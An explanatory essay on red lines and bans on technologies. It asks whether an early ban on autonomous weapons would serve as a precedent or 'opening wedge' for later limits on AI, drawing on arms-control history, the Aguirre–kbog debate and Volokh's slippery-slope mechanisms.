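# Red Lines and the Strategic Value of Early Bans on Technologies

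## What is a red line, and how does a ban differ from other limits on a technology?

A red line, in the politics of technology, is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. Governments have set such limits on chemical and biological weapons and on anti-personnel landmines, and in recent years scientists and campaigners have asked for similar limits on some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Some campaigners want to ban one dangerous technology, ideally before it comes into wide use, partly because they expect that winning one ban will make limits on related technologies easier to win. Critics doubt that bans spread in this way, and some of them think bans should not spread. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing a few terms, which both sides often use loosely.

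The opposite of a red line is a managed risk, a danger that people accept for some benefit while taking precautions to keep it small. A parent who drives a child to school because the walk is long accepts a slight chance of a crash and fastens the seat belts. Driving drunk is a red line, so a parent who has been drinking should not drive, no matter how late the child will be for school.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, built its general method on this everyday distinction. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts hazardous activities into three regions. Risks in the bottom region are so small that the regulator usually asks for no further precautions. People tolerate risks in the middle region for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that whoever runs the activity keeps those risks as low as is reasonably practicable. Risks in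 the top region are unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". HSE puts the limit of what is tolerable at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE allows that there may be "exceptional reasons" to keep an activity going above this limit, and accepts that the limit moves over time and between peace and war.

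Britain's Health and Safety Executive sees problems both with fixed limits and with weighing costs and benefits case by case. Weighing alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit would justify any hazard, including those that some people consider morally unacceptable. But fixed limits tend to rest on unrealistic worst cases, so their costs can far exceed their benefits. AI researchers disagree on similar grounds. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another worried that lines drawn too early would hinder beneficial work. A third said that the more concretely a red line is worded, the further it drifts from the danger that prompted it.

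Many official "red lines" allow a risk as long as it is managed. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify risk thresholds that the most advanced AI systems must not cross without effective mitigation, so a developer with good enough safeguards may cross them. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses the term more strictly, for "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain AI uses and behaviours.

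Company promises fall between bans and looser limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, lists red lines separately from "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to take specific steps if its AI reaches a given level of capability. At the highest level, the version of OpenAI's framework described in the report required the company to halt further development until its safeguards met a stated standard. That requirement is stricter than many laws, but OpenAI can change it.

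### What a ban can forbid

A ban, or prohibition, is a rule forbidding the use, possession, development or sale of something. A red line is a judgement about what nobody should do, and a ban is the usual way of putting that judgement into law. Many bans express no such judgement, because they apply only under certain conditions or allow exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats red lines as a subset of prohibitions, those on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It takes that wording from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 open letter.

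A ban's effect depends on which activities it forbids. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but a country that signed it could go on making and storing them. Under a ban on use alone, an army can go to war with these weapons ready, restrained only by a promise not to use them. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, published by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, places the protocol at the start of a long effort that led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans development, production and stockpiling.

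The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a recent example of a ban on possession. Making or sharing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse was already a crime there, but owning a program built to produce them was not. The Act makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply such a program, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It includes defences for people who received the program without asking for it and did not keep it for long, and for people who had no reason to suspect what it was. As of August 2026, the offence had not yet taken effect.

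A rule can also forbid a capability, meaning something a system is able to do, whether or not anyone ever uses it. In the Australian state of New South Wales, the government's AI assessment framework sets limits on self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself. Government agencies there must follow the framework under an administrative circular, not a statute.

How a rule is enforced depends on what it bans. Schwab and colleagues point out that a ban on a use requires somebody to police conduct, whereas a ban on a capability requires somebody to test the system beforehand. In the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed, none of them home to a leading AI developer, prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumbered prohibitions on what AI can do by nearly four to one. Even among the 39 absolute bans in the survey, 27 named no means of detecting a breach.

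One rule may cover several objects at once. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom-of-expression organisation that supports red lines for AI, compared the face recognition bans adopted by a number of American cities, which differ considerably in what they cover. Some forbid city officials to obtain, retain, access or use the technology. Others also forbid officials to use information that an outside party got from it. Some cover only purchases, while others also cover gifts, which matters because companies sometimes donate their systems to public bodies. Several cities exempted criminal investigations, where a mistaken match can lead to someone being jailed.

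### Moratoriums, licences and safety standards

A moratorium is a ban with an end date or with stated conditions for lifting it. In 2019, after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of gene-edited twins, Lander, Baylis and colleagues proposed one in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. They wrote that they did not mean a permanent ban. Each country would voluntarily commit to approving no births from edited sperm, eggs or embryos for a fixed period, and after that to approving them only under certain conditions. The scientists suggested that five years "might be appropriate", according to MIT Technology Review, which described their proposal as a call for a "total ban" until countries had agreed a framework. But the moratorium would have covered only this use of gene editing, not the technology's development. Laboratory research could continue, and so could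 the editing of cells that parents do not pass on to their children, as The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explained.

In practice, bans and moratoriums differ mostly in who has to act. Opponents of a ban must gather the votes to repeal it, while supporters of a moratorium with an end date must gather the votes to extend it before it lapses. Neither is permanent, and some American cities have already reversed their bans on face recognition. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 regards moratoriums as a possible path to bans because they leave time for debate and can build momentum, though it is assessing its own tactics.

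A licensing system forbids an activity to everyone except those an authority has approved. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says regulators normally reserve licensing for activities that could endanger large numbers of people, such as making explosives, running nuclear installations or doing certain work with asbestos. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. Ministers asked for proposals, and the safety authorities proposed licensing companies that take young people canoeing, caving or climbing, although they noted in the same document that the historic risk of death was low. The public still wanted the rules, which came into force in 1996. How strictly a society limits an activity depends on how people feel about the risk as well as on its size.

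A safety standard is looser than a ban because anyone who meets it may go ahead. Carmakers, for example, may sell cars as long as they fit seat belts. California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models requires even less. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring developers to assess and report on risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law does not forbid anyone to build a model that poses such risks.

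These categories overlap at the edges. A safety standard that nobody can meet is in effect a ban until somebody can meet it. Under the proposal in the essay on global red lines, developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, much as a nuclear operator must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor. According to the essay, the makers of today's large language models probably cannot supply such proof. A government that adopted the proposal would be setting a standard, but the effect would be close to a moratorium until engineers found a method of proof.

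### Why most technologies are mixed-use

A mixed-use technology has both harmful and beneficial uses. Many writers call such technology "dual-use", but in arms control that term usually means having both military and civilian uses. Even in this narrower sense, dual use is "the rule rather than the exception", the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe write in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A large rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead, and a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for catching someone else's satellite. The overlap between harmful and beneficial uses is wider still when non-military harms, such as fraud or abusive images, are included.

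A technology performs some task, such as lifting a load, growing a microbe or generating a picture, and the harm depends on who uses it and on whom. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about AI. They call a model's capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because whether harm follows also depends on what attackers do and how well their targets defend themselves.

Technologies vary in how closely their peaceful and harmful uses are mixed. Vaynman and Volpe observe that anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, while many military drones look just like civilian ones. An agreement is still possible when a technology has peaceful uses, since by their account every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian value. But whoever drafts the rule must then say which uses or versions it covers. The British offence covers only programs "made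 or adapted" for creating abuse images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that offenders usually retrain off-the-shelf AI models, and that the offence will not criminalise the developers of those models. Some treaties take the opposite approach, known as the general purpose criterion, and ban a substance for every purpose except those on a permitted list.

### Legal and political precedent

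A ban on one technology seldom sets a binding precedent for another, as a court ruling can. In countries such as Britain and the United States, a lower court must follow a higher court's ruling when a similar case comes up. A treaty, however, generally binds the states that join it only on the matters it covers, so the treaty against landmines does not oblige anyone to ban armed drones. Similarly, a parliament that has outlawed one device does not have to outlaw the next.

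Political precedent is weaker and harder to observe. It is an earlier decision that makes a similar later one easier to propose, defend or copy, without legally binding anyone. A minister can point to it, officials can borrow its wording, and opponents can no longer object that it has never been done. In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its officials from using face recognition. Berkeley, Cambridge and Boston were among the cities that followed, though no law required them to. It is less clear whether San Francisco's example influenced them, because ARTICLE 19 gives much of the credit for these bans to civil society groups, whose campaigns might have succeeded in Boston even without San Francisco's ban. These cities also all banned the same technology, whereas campaigners who want a first ban for the sake of later ones have the more ambitious hope that a ban on one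 technology will help to limit a different one.

The dispute over early bans as political precedents is about whether one ban makes others more likely and whether a ban is the right instrument to copy. The campaigners' case depends on the answer to both being yes, because if bans spread to technologies whose good uses are worth keeping, each of those bans will do some harm.

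## What is the opening wedge argument, and who has made it?

The opening wedge argument is that winning one ban makes bans or limits on related technologies more likely. The image comes from splitting logs, where the thin edge of a wedge opens a crack for the thick part. People often use the argument to oppose a small measure because larger ones might follow. Campaigners for early bans also expect one measure to lead to others, but they welcome that. The origin of the phrase in arms control is uncertain, and the writers who have done most to apply the argument to AI speak of a roadblock or a precedent instead.

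The opening wedge argument is older than the debate about AI. In July 1963, President John F. Kennedy told Americans about the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Kennedy first said what the treaty would not end, including war and arms, and then called it "an important first step". The Soviet Union had first proposed a test ban in 1955, as part of a comprehensive disarmament plan.

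American campaigners used similar reasoning in the 1980s to pursue a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but with so many qualifications that it had no effect on policy. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), activists then concentrated on a test ban as a concrete step towards the freeze, and in 1992 Congress voted to stop funding tests. Kennedy and the freeze activists hoped that one limit on nuclear weapons would lead to another, whereas campaigners on AI hope that limits on one technology will lead to limits on the next.

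### From a roadblock to a dry run

In the late 1980s Mark Gubrud, later a physicist, interned at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington. His task was to propose arms control for nanotechnology, the engineering of very small parts. He tells the story in a 2016 guest post for IEEE Spectrum, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* He decided that the problem was the new kinds of things that smaller and more complex machines would make possible, not tiny rifles. One of his first ideas was to ban machines from deciding to kill. In 1988 a US Navy air defence system had mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, and Gubrud partly blamed people for relying too much on complex automation under time pressure.

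Gubrud chose this target partly because he thought he could win. He reasoned that most people would agree there should be no killer robots, which made machine killing "a bright red line" where a wider arms race might be stopped. At first people mostly stared at him, and military people angrily denied that anyone would let a machine decide when to fire. By 2013 a movement supported the idea. Gubrud (2013), in *Stopping Killer Robots*, called armed autonomous robots the "most salient" issue in a robot arms race that was already under way. Gubrud (2014), in an article with the same title, wrote that public opinion ran strongly against these weapons, but that the major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society.

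Gubrud expected combat to become so fast and complex that armies would have to hand decisions to machines, so a ban on machine killing would act as a roadblock, slowing the arms race directly even if no government ever cited it as a precedent in a debate about another technology. In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI professionals, roboticists and others made a similar case in an open letter, which Human Rights Watch (2015) welcomed. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large risks from new technologies. Its last line, which Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reproduced, presented a ban on offensive autonomous weapons as the way to prevent a military AI arms race.

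FLI added the claim about precedent in June 2020, when Jones (2020) wrote in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* that the line drawn on lethal autonomy would set a precedent for later discussions of how to govern AI. Jones argued that if people accept that software may decide to kill, they will find it hard to insist on human responsibility in subtler cases, such as AI in courts and hospitals. Jones also wrote that if states cannot avoid an arms race in these weapons, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they could avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

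Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, gave a fuller version that November in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020). He was addressing readers who worried about threats to humanity's survival but doubted that these weapons were an important one. He called governing autonomous weapons a dry run, and a precedent, for governing AGI. Governing AGI would require rival powers to cooperate, he argued, and the methods and institutions for that would take time to develop. Bodies that work on AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military matters because agreement is easier without them, so they get no practice with the conflicts of national interest that Aguirre expected in the worst kind of AGI race. Governing autonomous weapons would provide that practice on a subject where, in his view, most AI researchers already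 agreed.

Aguirre had two other reasons for wanting limits. He thought cheap armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, and that autonomous weapons in general could start wars or escalate them, possibly to nuclear war. Someone who accepts either reason can support a ban without believing it will lead to anything else. The opening wedge argument matters most to people who find the case for the ban itself weak, or who have to choose between this campaign and another.

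### The argument in five premises

Neither Gubrud nor Aguirre sets the argument out step by step, but it appears to need five premises:

1. The first ban is winnable.
2. Winning it changes the conditions for later limits, for instance by leaving behind a precedent, an institution or experienced negotiators.
3. The later targets are similar enough to the first for those changes to help.
4. The first campaign does not use up what later campaigns will need.
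5. The later limits are desirable.

If each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. A campaigner could reasonably accept those odds if the later limits mattered enough. But the more those limits matter, the worse it is to be wrong about the fourth premise, because the first campaign would then have damaged the more important later one.

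### Winning the first ban

Campaigners had good reasons to think they could win a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which began organising the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, argued that past disarmament treaties showed that a ban would be achievable and effective. Gubrud cites a 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which Americans opposed the weapons by two to one and military personnel were among those most opposed. Aguirre cites a European poll in which 73% of people supported a treaty, though he notes that the campaign commissioned it and that most people probably know little about the subject. He also thought that few arms makers were yet profiting from weapons that a treaty might ban.

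Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, who are AI researchers, would prefer that nobody had ever developed killer robots. But in a 2024 conference presentation they argued that states would not agree to a ban because too many such weapons already existed and they were too useful. They observed that the weapons states do ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently inhumane or ineffective. They proposed limits on use, development and degree of autonomy instead. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, raised a problem of definition, since lethal autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to many weapons, perhaps most, rather than a weapon in itself.

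Aguirre answers this kind of objection by proposing a narrower ban. He wrote that the first weapons to ban should be those that are easy to abuse but would give the major powers little edge in war. His example was the "slaughterbot", a small, cheap drone that hunts people. He would generally leave automated missile defences alone, and would let negotiators settle the cases in between.

But a narrower ban is also a weaker precedent. In an exchange with Aguirre, a writer using the pseudonym kbog, who had defended autonomous weapons at length a year earlier, doubted that the weapons were an easy target, since defence companies might lobby for them. kbog suggested that states would more easily agree on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cares about a treaty on internet connectivity, and that the point was to show that states can agree on something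 that matters to armies. If so, a ban on a weapon that major powers hardly want would prove little, and there may be no weapon that they value but would still readily agree to ban.

The slaughterbot has also become a worse candidate for an opening wedge since 2020. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, wrote in 2026 that slaughterbots were a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields and that the US military had established an Autonomous Warfare Command. United Nations talks began in 2014, and in 2026 states had yet to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. If the campaign for a ban fails, and Jones is right that losing the fight over weapons makes a reckless AGI race almost unavoidable, opponents of AGI limits will be able to cite the defeat as evidence that they will win.

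### What a first ban would leave behind

The way people draft treaties gives the second premise some support. In a report, Human Rights Watch found precedent for every element of a treaty on autonomous weapons, both in international law and in non-binding principles on AI. It was responding to states that had suggested the novelty of these weapons would make a treaty especially complicated, and it warned that drafting from scratch could slow negotiations unnecessarily. Earlier agreements can therefore save later negotiators work, but they do not make governments want a treaty, and these precedents had not yet produced one on autonomous weapons.

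Two readers, whom Aguirre's replies identify as Ben and Oliver, challenged him in the discussion under his post. Ben expected that a treaty on autonomous weapons would improve neither the military use of machine learning nor the development of AGI. One popular proposal would require a human "in the loop" to approve each attack. Ben pointed out that somebody in an office could press "confirm" every time without understanding the choice, in which case the treaty would set a precedent for rules that change nothing.

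kbog asked what anyone had learned from the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, that would help states coordinate on AGI. The comparison is fair, since a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. Aguirre preferred to compare autonomous weapons with biological ones, and said that the Biological Weapons Convention had taught the world something about governing dangerous technology. He did not say what. Jones suggests one possible lesson, that the convention has done more good than harm without any enforcement mechanism. That is encouraging for a ban on weapons. It is less encouraging for AGI, where Jones expects a winner-take-all race, because a state that kept to an unenforced rule could lose everything to one that cheated.

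### Weapons treaties and AI built by companies

Aguirre based the third premise on parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Rivals may race to build both, possibly in secret. Governments are certain to be involved with autonomous weapons and likely to be involved with AGI. In both cases, people could lose control of systems that behave unpredictably. Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

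Ben objected that there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AI system would come from efforts to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and did not see why treaties about warfare would be the right tool in that case. Aguirre largely conceded the point. If AGI came from the private sector and governments played a minor part, he said, work on autonomous weapons would be a less relevant precedent and work at bodies like the OECD a more relevant one. Since nobody could know who would build AGI, he thought it sensible to prepare for several possibilities.

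This concession makes the third premise depend on how AI develops. Companies now build the most capable AI, which favours Ben, although armies use some of it. In February 2026, during a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, Max Tegmark of FLI said that people's safety must not depend on a company's internal policy, and urged lawmakers to write "overwhelmingly popular red lines" into law. A weapons treaty could cover how an army uses a company's AI, but not how the company trains it or how capable it becomes, and most limits on AGI would have to control training and capability.

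### The exchange on finite goodwill

Ben also worried that a treaty on autonomous weapons would "spend all the goodwill" that countries and companies had for global rules on AI. Aguirre saw no basis for thinking that goodwill towards international agreements was in "finite supply". He expected each agreement to provide precedents and mechanisms for the next, in "more of a virtuous than self-limiting cycle". But he allowed that treaties might be more like ordinary lawmaking, where a party has limited political capital. He thought a sensible treaty on powerful AI was clearly more important than one on weapons, but he doubted that anyone would have to choose between them.

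Ben then explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If a group won a pointless and costly rule on military machine learning, AI companies would expect more rules of the same kind and fight them. Ben thought this had already happened in medicine, where researchers often treat the US Food and Drug Administration and research ethics boards as adversaries.

The two positions are compatible if goodwill grows after a rule that works and shrinks after one that does not. In that case, the quality of the first ban matters more than having won it, and a campaign that accepts a weak treaty to set a precedent may end up worse off than one that waits. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence on whether a first success raises or lowers support for the next step, although researchers can measure this.

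Oliver worried about the campaigners' reputation, arguing that people will trust a group to design laws only if they trust it not to push for bad or unnecessary ones. FLI worked on both autonomous weapons and the safety of advanced AI, so a misjudgement about weapons would damage its credibility on AI safety, which Oliver considered more important. Both critics wanted to see a workable proposal before a campaign. Aguirre's post sketches one that would prohibit some classes of weapon and set rules for the rest on matters such as tracking, attribution and human control, but it leaves the hardest cases to negotiators.

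Aguirre replied that staying out of the debate would not prevent bad policy, because armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever campaigners do. He thought that policy would probably be better with advice from people who understand the technology. Others had told him that advocates who opposed the weapons would antagonise the US government and so lose their influence on other issues. He called this "terribly misguided", because limits on the weapons would serve American security and because people in the government do not all hold the same opinion.

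He also objected to Oliver's comparison with business regulation. He argued that an arms treaty is mainly a promise between states about what their armies will make and buy, and that the Biological Weapons Convention had left the biotechnology industry healthy. The convention had arguably even helped the industry by keeping it from being associated with horrifying weapons. Aguirre counted the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as another success, but Oliver disagreed, having heard from legal experts that the treaty was so ambiguous that nobody knew what it implied.

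Aguirre's defence weakens the third premise, which requires a weapons treaty to resemble rules on AI developers. To show that a treaty would not sour relations with AI companies, he called such rules a relatively distinct issue. But the less a treaty resembles a limit on AI companies, the less it will annoy them and the less useful it will be as a precedent for limiting what they build.

### Whether the later limits are worth having

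kbog's most important objection was to the fifth premise. In kbog (2019), *On AI weapons*, the writer had found no compelling reason to oppose autonomous weapons and thought that they might do more good than harm. Under Aguirre's post, kbog accepted that these weapons could be a useful rehearsal for AGI, and concluded that banning them altogether would therefore be a mistake. The world should be laying the groundwork for developing AGI safely and responsibly, kbog argued, and not for banning it. If armies have to make autonomous systems reliable and decide how those systems should handle moral dilemmas, they will learn things that AGI developers will need. A total ban would end the rehearsal.

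Aguirre could not see what a ban would sacrifice. He thought rival governments should practise deciding which choices people may hand over to machines, and a ban would be one result of that decision. He added that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon. Engineers could still practise on non-lethal and defensive systems, and judges could practise deciding which life-and-death decisions to delegate.

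That is a good answer to the worry about lost practice, provided the ban stays narrow. It does not address kbog's other point, that people who copy a ban will usually get another ban. Aguirre wrote about governing AGI, which could mean a safety standard or a licence, but the precedent he proposed was mostly a prohibition. A government that wanted safety standards for AGI would learn more from an earlier safety standard.

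Oliver had a more general reason to doubt the fifth premise. If most regulation does more harm than good, as Oliver believes, then it is a drawback when one rule makes the next easier to pass. Aguirre considered this view of regulation extreme and cited the rules on seat belts, asbestos and leaded petrol as clear successes, though he granted that some laws, such as certain drug prohibitions, had been almost entirely harmful. These examples don't settle whether a limit on AGI would be good, because that depends on its terms.

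Many supporters of the first ban do not want the later ones. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that most of those calling for a ban on autonomous weapons supported research on AI and robotics. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigned for the ban, opened his account of the campaign, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology, by explaining that he did not want to ban all military uses of AI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worried in 2015 that people who saw AI as an apocalyptic threat might target researchers, and Popular Science counted scientists who shared his worry among the ban's supporters. These allies made the first ban easier to win, but many of them backed it because they regarded autonomous weapons as an exception. Campaigners may lose their support by telling them that the ban is the first of several, but if they keep quiet about it, they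 will have to win these allies over again for the next ban.

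## How could one ban make the next one easier?

People who fear a slippery slope and people who hope for an opening wedge both expect one ban to make further bans easier. The American columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total ban on guns, called a ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic". He thought its only real justification was to get the public used to regulation before the government confiscated weapons. Opponents of gun control have long warned of the same sequence.

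Theories about slippery slopes therefore apply to wedges too. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) describes several very different ways one decision could lead other people to make a second. He relies mostly on hypothetical cases drawn from American disputes over guns, drugs and surveillance, so the article explains how this could happen but not how often it does.

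In many cases, there is no reason to expect one ban to make the next one easier. Suppose that 30% of voters want no police cameras on the streets, 40% want plain cameras, and 30% want cameras with face recognition, and that voters at each extreme would rather have plain cameras than the opposite extreme. The 40% can vote with the face recognition supporters to install cameras, then with the camera opponents to keep face recognition out. As long as nobody's preferences change, the 40% get what they want both times. A first ban can lead to a second only if it changes something, such as what voters think, who campaigns or how much enforcement costs.

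### Wording that later drafters can copy

The simplest way a ban can make the next one easier is by giving its drafters a text to start from, with a definition of the target and a list of exceptions that governments have already accepted. States started from such a text in 1899, when they followed an 1868 ban on exploding bullets with one on expanding bullets.

Laws sometimes influence court decisions on cases they do not govern. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered whether maritime law allowed claims for wrongful death. No federal statute settled the case. The Court observed that every American state had passed a law allowing such claims in other settings, and it treated those laws as evidence of a general policy that extended beyond their own terms. Volokh gives other examples, including a California decision on shared fault in accidents that relied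 partly on statutory changes in 25 states. A single ban would give judges much less evidence of a general policy than the dozens of laws available in these cases.

Copying an earlier ban also works badly when the next target is a different kind of thing. A treaty can name landmines and forbid states to own them. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that nobody can ban autonomous weapons as a category, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. They support a rule that people must keep meaningful control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. Because such a rule would require certain conduct, its drafters could borrow little from a treaty that prohibits owning certain weapons.

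### Grafting a new target onto an old one

Grafting means winning support for a new ban by linking its target to something already condemned. The political scientist Richard Price applied the term to the campaign against anti-personnel landmines in a 1998 article. Armies had routinely used landmines for decades, so campaigners could hardly present them as new and shocking. Instead, they appealed to the principle that soldiers must distinguish between fighters and civilians. They also compared mines with chemical weapons, which most governments already condemned and which, like mines, harm whoever happens to be there.

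To make a graft, campaigners persuade their audience that the new weapon shares the feature that made people condemn the old one. Campaigners against blinding lasers, for example, could recall the soldiers whom gas had blinded in the First World War. Opponents then have to explain why the new weapon deserves an exception. The two bans don't need to share any wording, but people must have been revolted by the older weapon. If governments give up a weapon mainly because they have little use for it, later campaigners can cite the treaty but will find little disgust to draw on.

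Grafting can also fail if the new weapon loses the feature it shared with the old one. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, see this risk in arguing that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. By that argument, the weapons would become acceptable once engineers solved the problem. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first, an objection that better sensors would not answer. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, some powerful figures in the disarmament community already suggest that robotic weapons could spare civilians by reducing human error. People who believe this would think robotic weapons compare favourably with landmines.

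### Campaigners who move on to the next target

Activists launched the international campaign against killer robots in London in April 2013. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who study disarmament campaigns, found the choice of target puzzling. The weapons had no identifiable victims yet, and no government had offered to lead the effort, as Canada had on landmines. Campaigns on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in populated areas were already taking up much of the activists' time and money.

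One explanation for the later campaigns is that the campaigners already had a coalition and wanted to use it. Since 1992, a similar group of organisations had campaigned against one weapon after another, and a small number of professionals had moved between them. A coalition is hard to build because its members must agree on aims, set up a central body and learn to trust each other. Maintaining one is much easier. Its members also gain knowledge of international law, military data and United Nations procedure that they can use in the next campaign. When Human Rights Watch published its report on killer robots, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva predicted that the organisation would bring in many of its former partners from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns.

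The political scientist John Kingdon called a similar process "spillover". According to a passage quoted on the web page *spill over*, it occurs when policy entrepreneurs, people who push for a particular policy, transfer a winning coalition from one issue to another. But much of what Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe doesn't depend on the campaign succeeding, since the staff would have had their contacts and expertise even if governments had rejected the landmine treaty.

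Winning a ban also gives a movement a reputation for winning. Legislators can only guess how many votes a movement controls, so Volokh expects them to treat its latest result as evidence. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill on handgun sales in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Victories also attract donors and volunteers, who would rather support a cause that seems to have a chance than one that looks lost. Momentum can also turn against a ban. New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923, four years after large majorities of American legislators had approved national Prohibition, and according to one history the repeal greatly encouraged Prohibition's opponents. An early ban that is soon reversed could likewise encourage opponents of later bans.

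A first law may also reduce the number of people with a reason to oppose the next. Volokh imagines a public that opposes a handgun ban by 52.5% to 47.5%. Half the people own guns, and 80% of owners oppose the ban, while 75% of non-owners support it. A new law then requires buyers to take costly safety classes, and over the years the share of owners falls to 40%. The public now supports the ban by 53% to 47%, although opinion within each group has not changed. Campaigners who want to ban a technology before it has many users or makers hope for a similar effect.

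An experienced coalition does not guarantee new laws. Ring-Ramirez and Earl, in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*, cite research in which environmental protests led to more congressional hearings but not more legislation. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and provisionally concluded that success depends on uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. Activists can take their money and partners to a new campaign, but whether governments are still undecided depends largely on the new target.

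Experienced campaigners can also choose the wrong target. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe "campaign pathologies", in which organisations compete so hard to be first on an issue that they start campaigns without enough money or political support. Such campaigns are likely to fail and draw attention away from other causes. Professionals also tend to steer their organisations towards issues that suit their own expertise, which makes another weapon a more natural next target than, say, a commercial AI system. The disarmament network was still sharing its methods in 2026, when the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* offered campaigners strategies for "challenging times".

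### How a ban can change public attitudes

Many people assume that if something is illegal, there is probably a good reason. Volokh's example is peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. Someone who knows nothing about it may reason that Congress must have consulted experts before banning it, so it is probably dangerous. This is a sensible shortcut for a busy person who thinks Congress is right, say, 70% of the time.

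Volokh sees the same habit in debates about right and wrong. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar powers over email and web browsing in 2001, most speakers on both sides argued about how closely the new tracking resembled the old, and few asked whether the telephone ruling had been right.

Volokh expects laws to change attitudes most when many people, or at least the swing voters, have no strong opinion. It also helps if people judge issues case by case instead of by a fixed ideology, if they trust lawmakers in that field, and if the question seems complicated enough to leave to experts. Volokh calls these conjectures unproven but plausible. AI rules seem to meet at least the complexity condition. Trust is less certain, because voters who see a law as a favour to an interest group will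 not take moral guidance from it.

The public must also draw a lesson broad enough to cover the next technology. When a city installs cameras to catch drivers who run red lights, some residents may conclude that it is acceptable for the government to photograph people who are breaking traffic laws. Others may conclude that it is acceptable to record anything people do in public. Only the second conclusion supports putting cameras on every street. Similarly, people could conclude from a ban on autonomous weapons that machines should not decide to kill, or more broadly that some kinds of AI are too dangerous to build. The narrower lesson is more obvious, and campaigners reinforce it whenever they win allies by presenting these weapons as a special case.

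People may also let a series of bans through without changing their minds, because each step is too small to fight over. Volokh imagines a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters would not bother to study the proposal, and some legislators who disliked it would give way to avoid looking like extremists. Several such steps could add up to a ban that would have failed if proposed all at once. This depends on opponents staying quiet, and groups such as the National Rifle Association exist partly to mobilize them.

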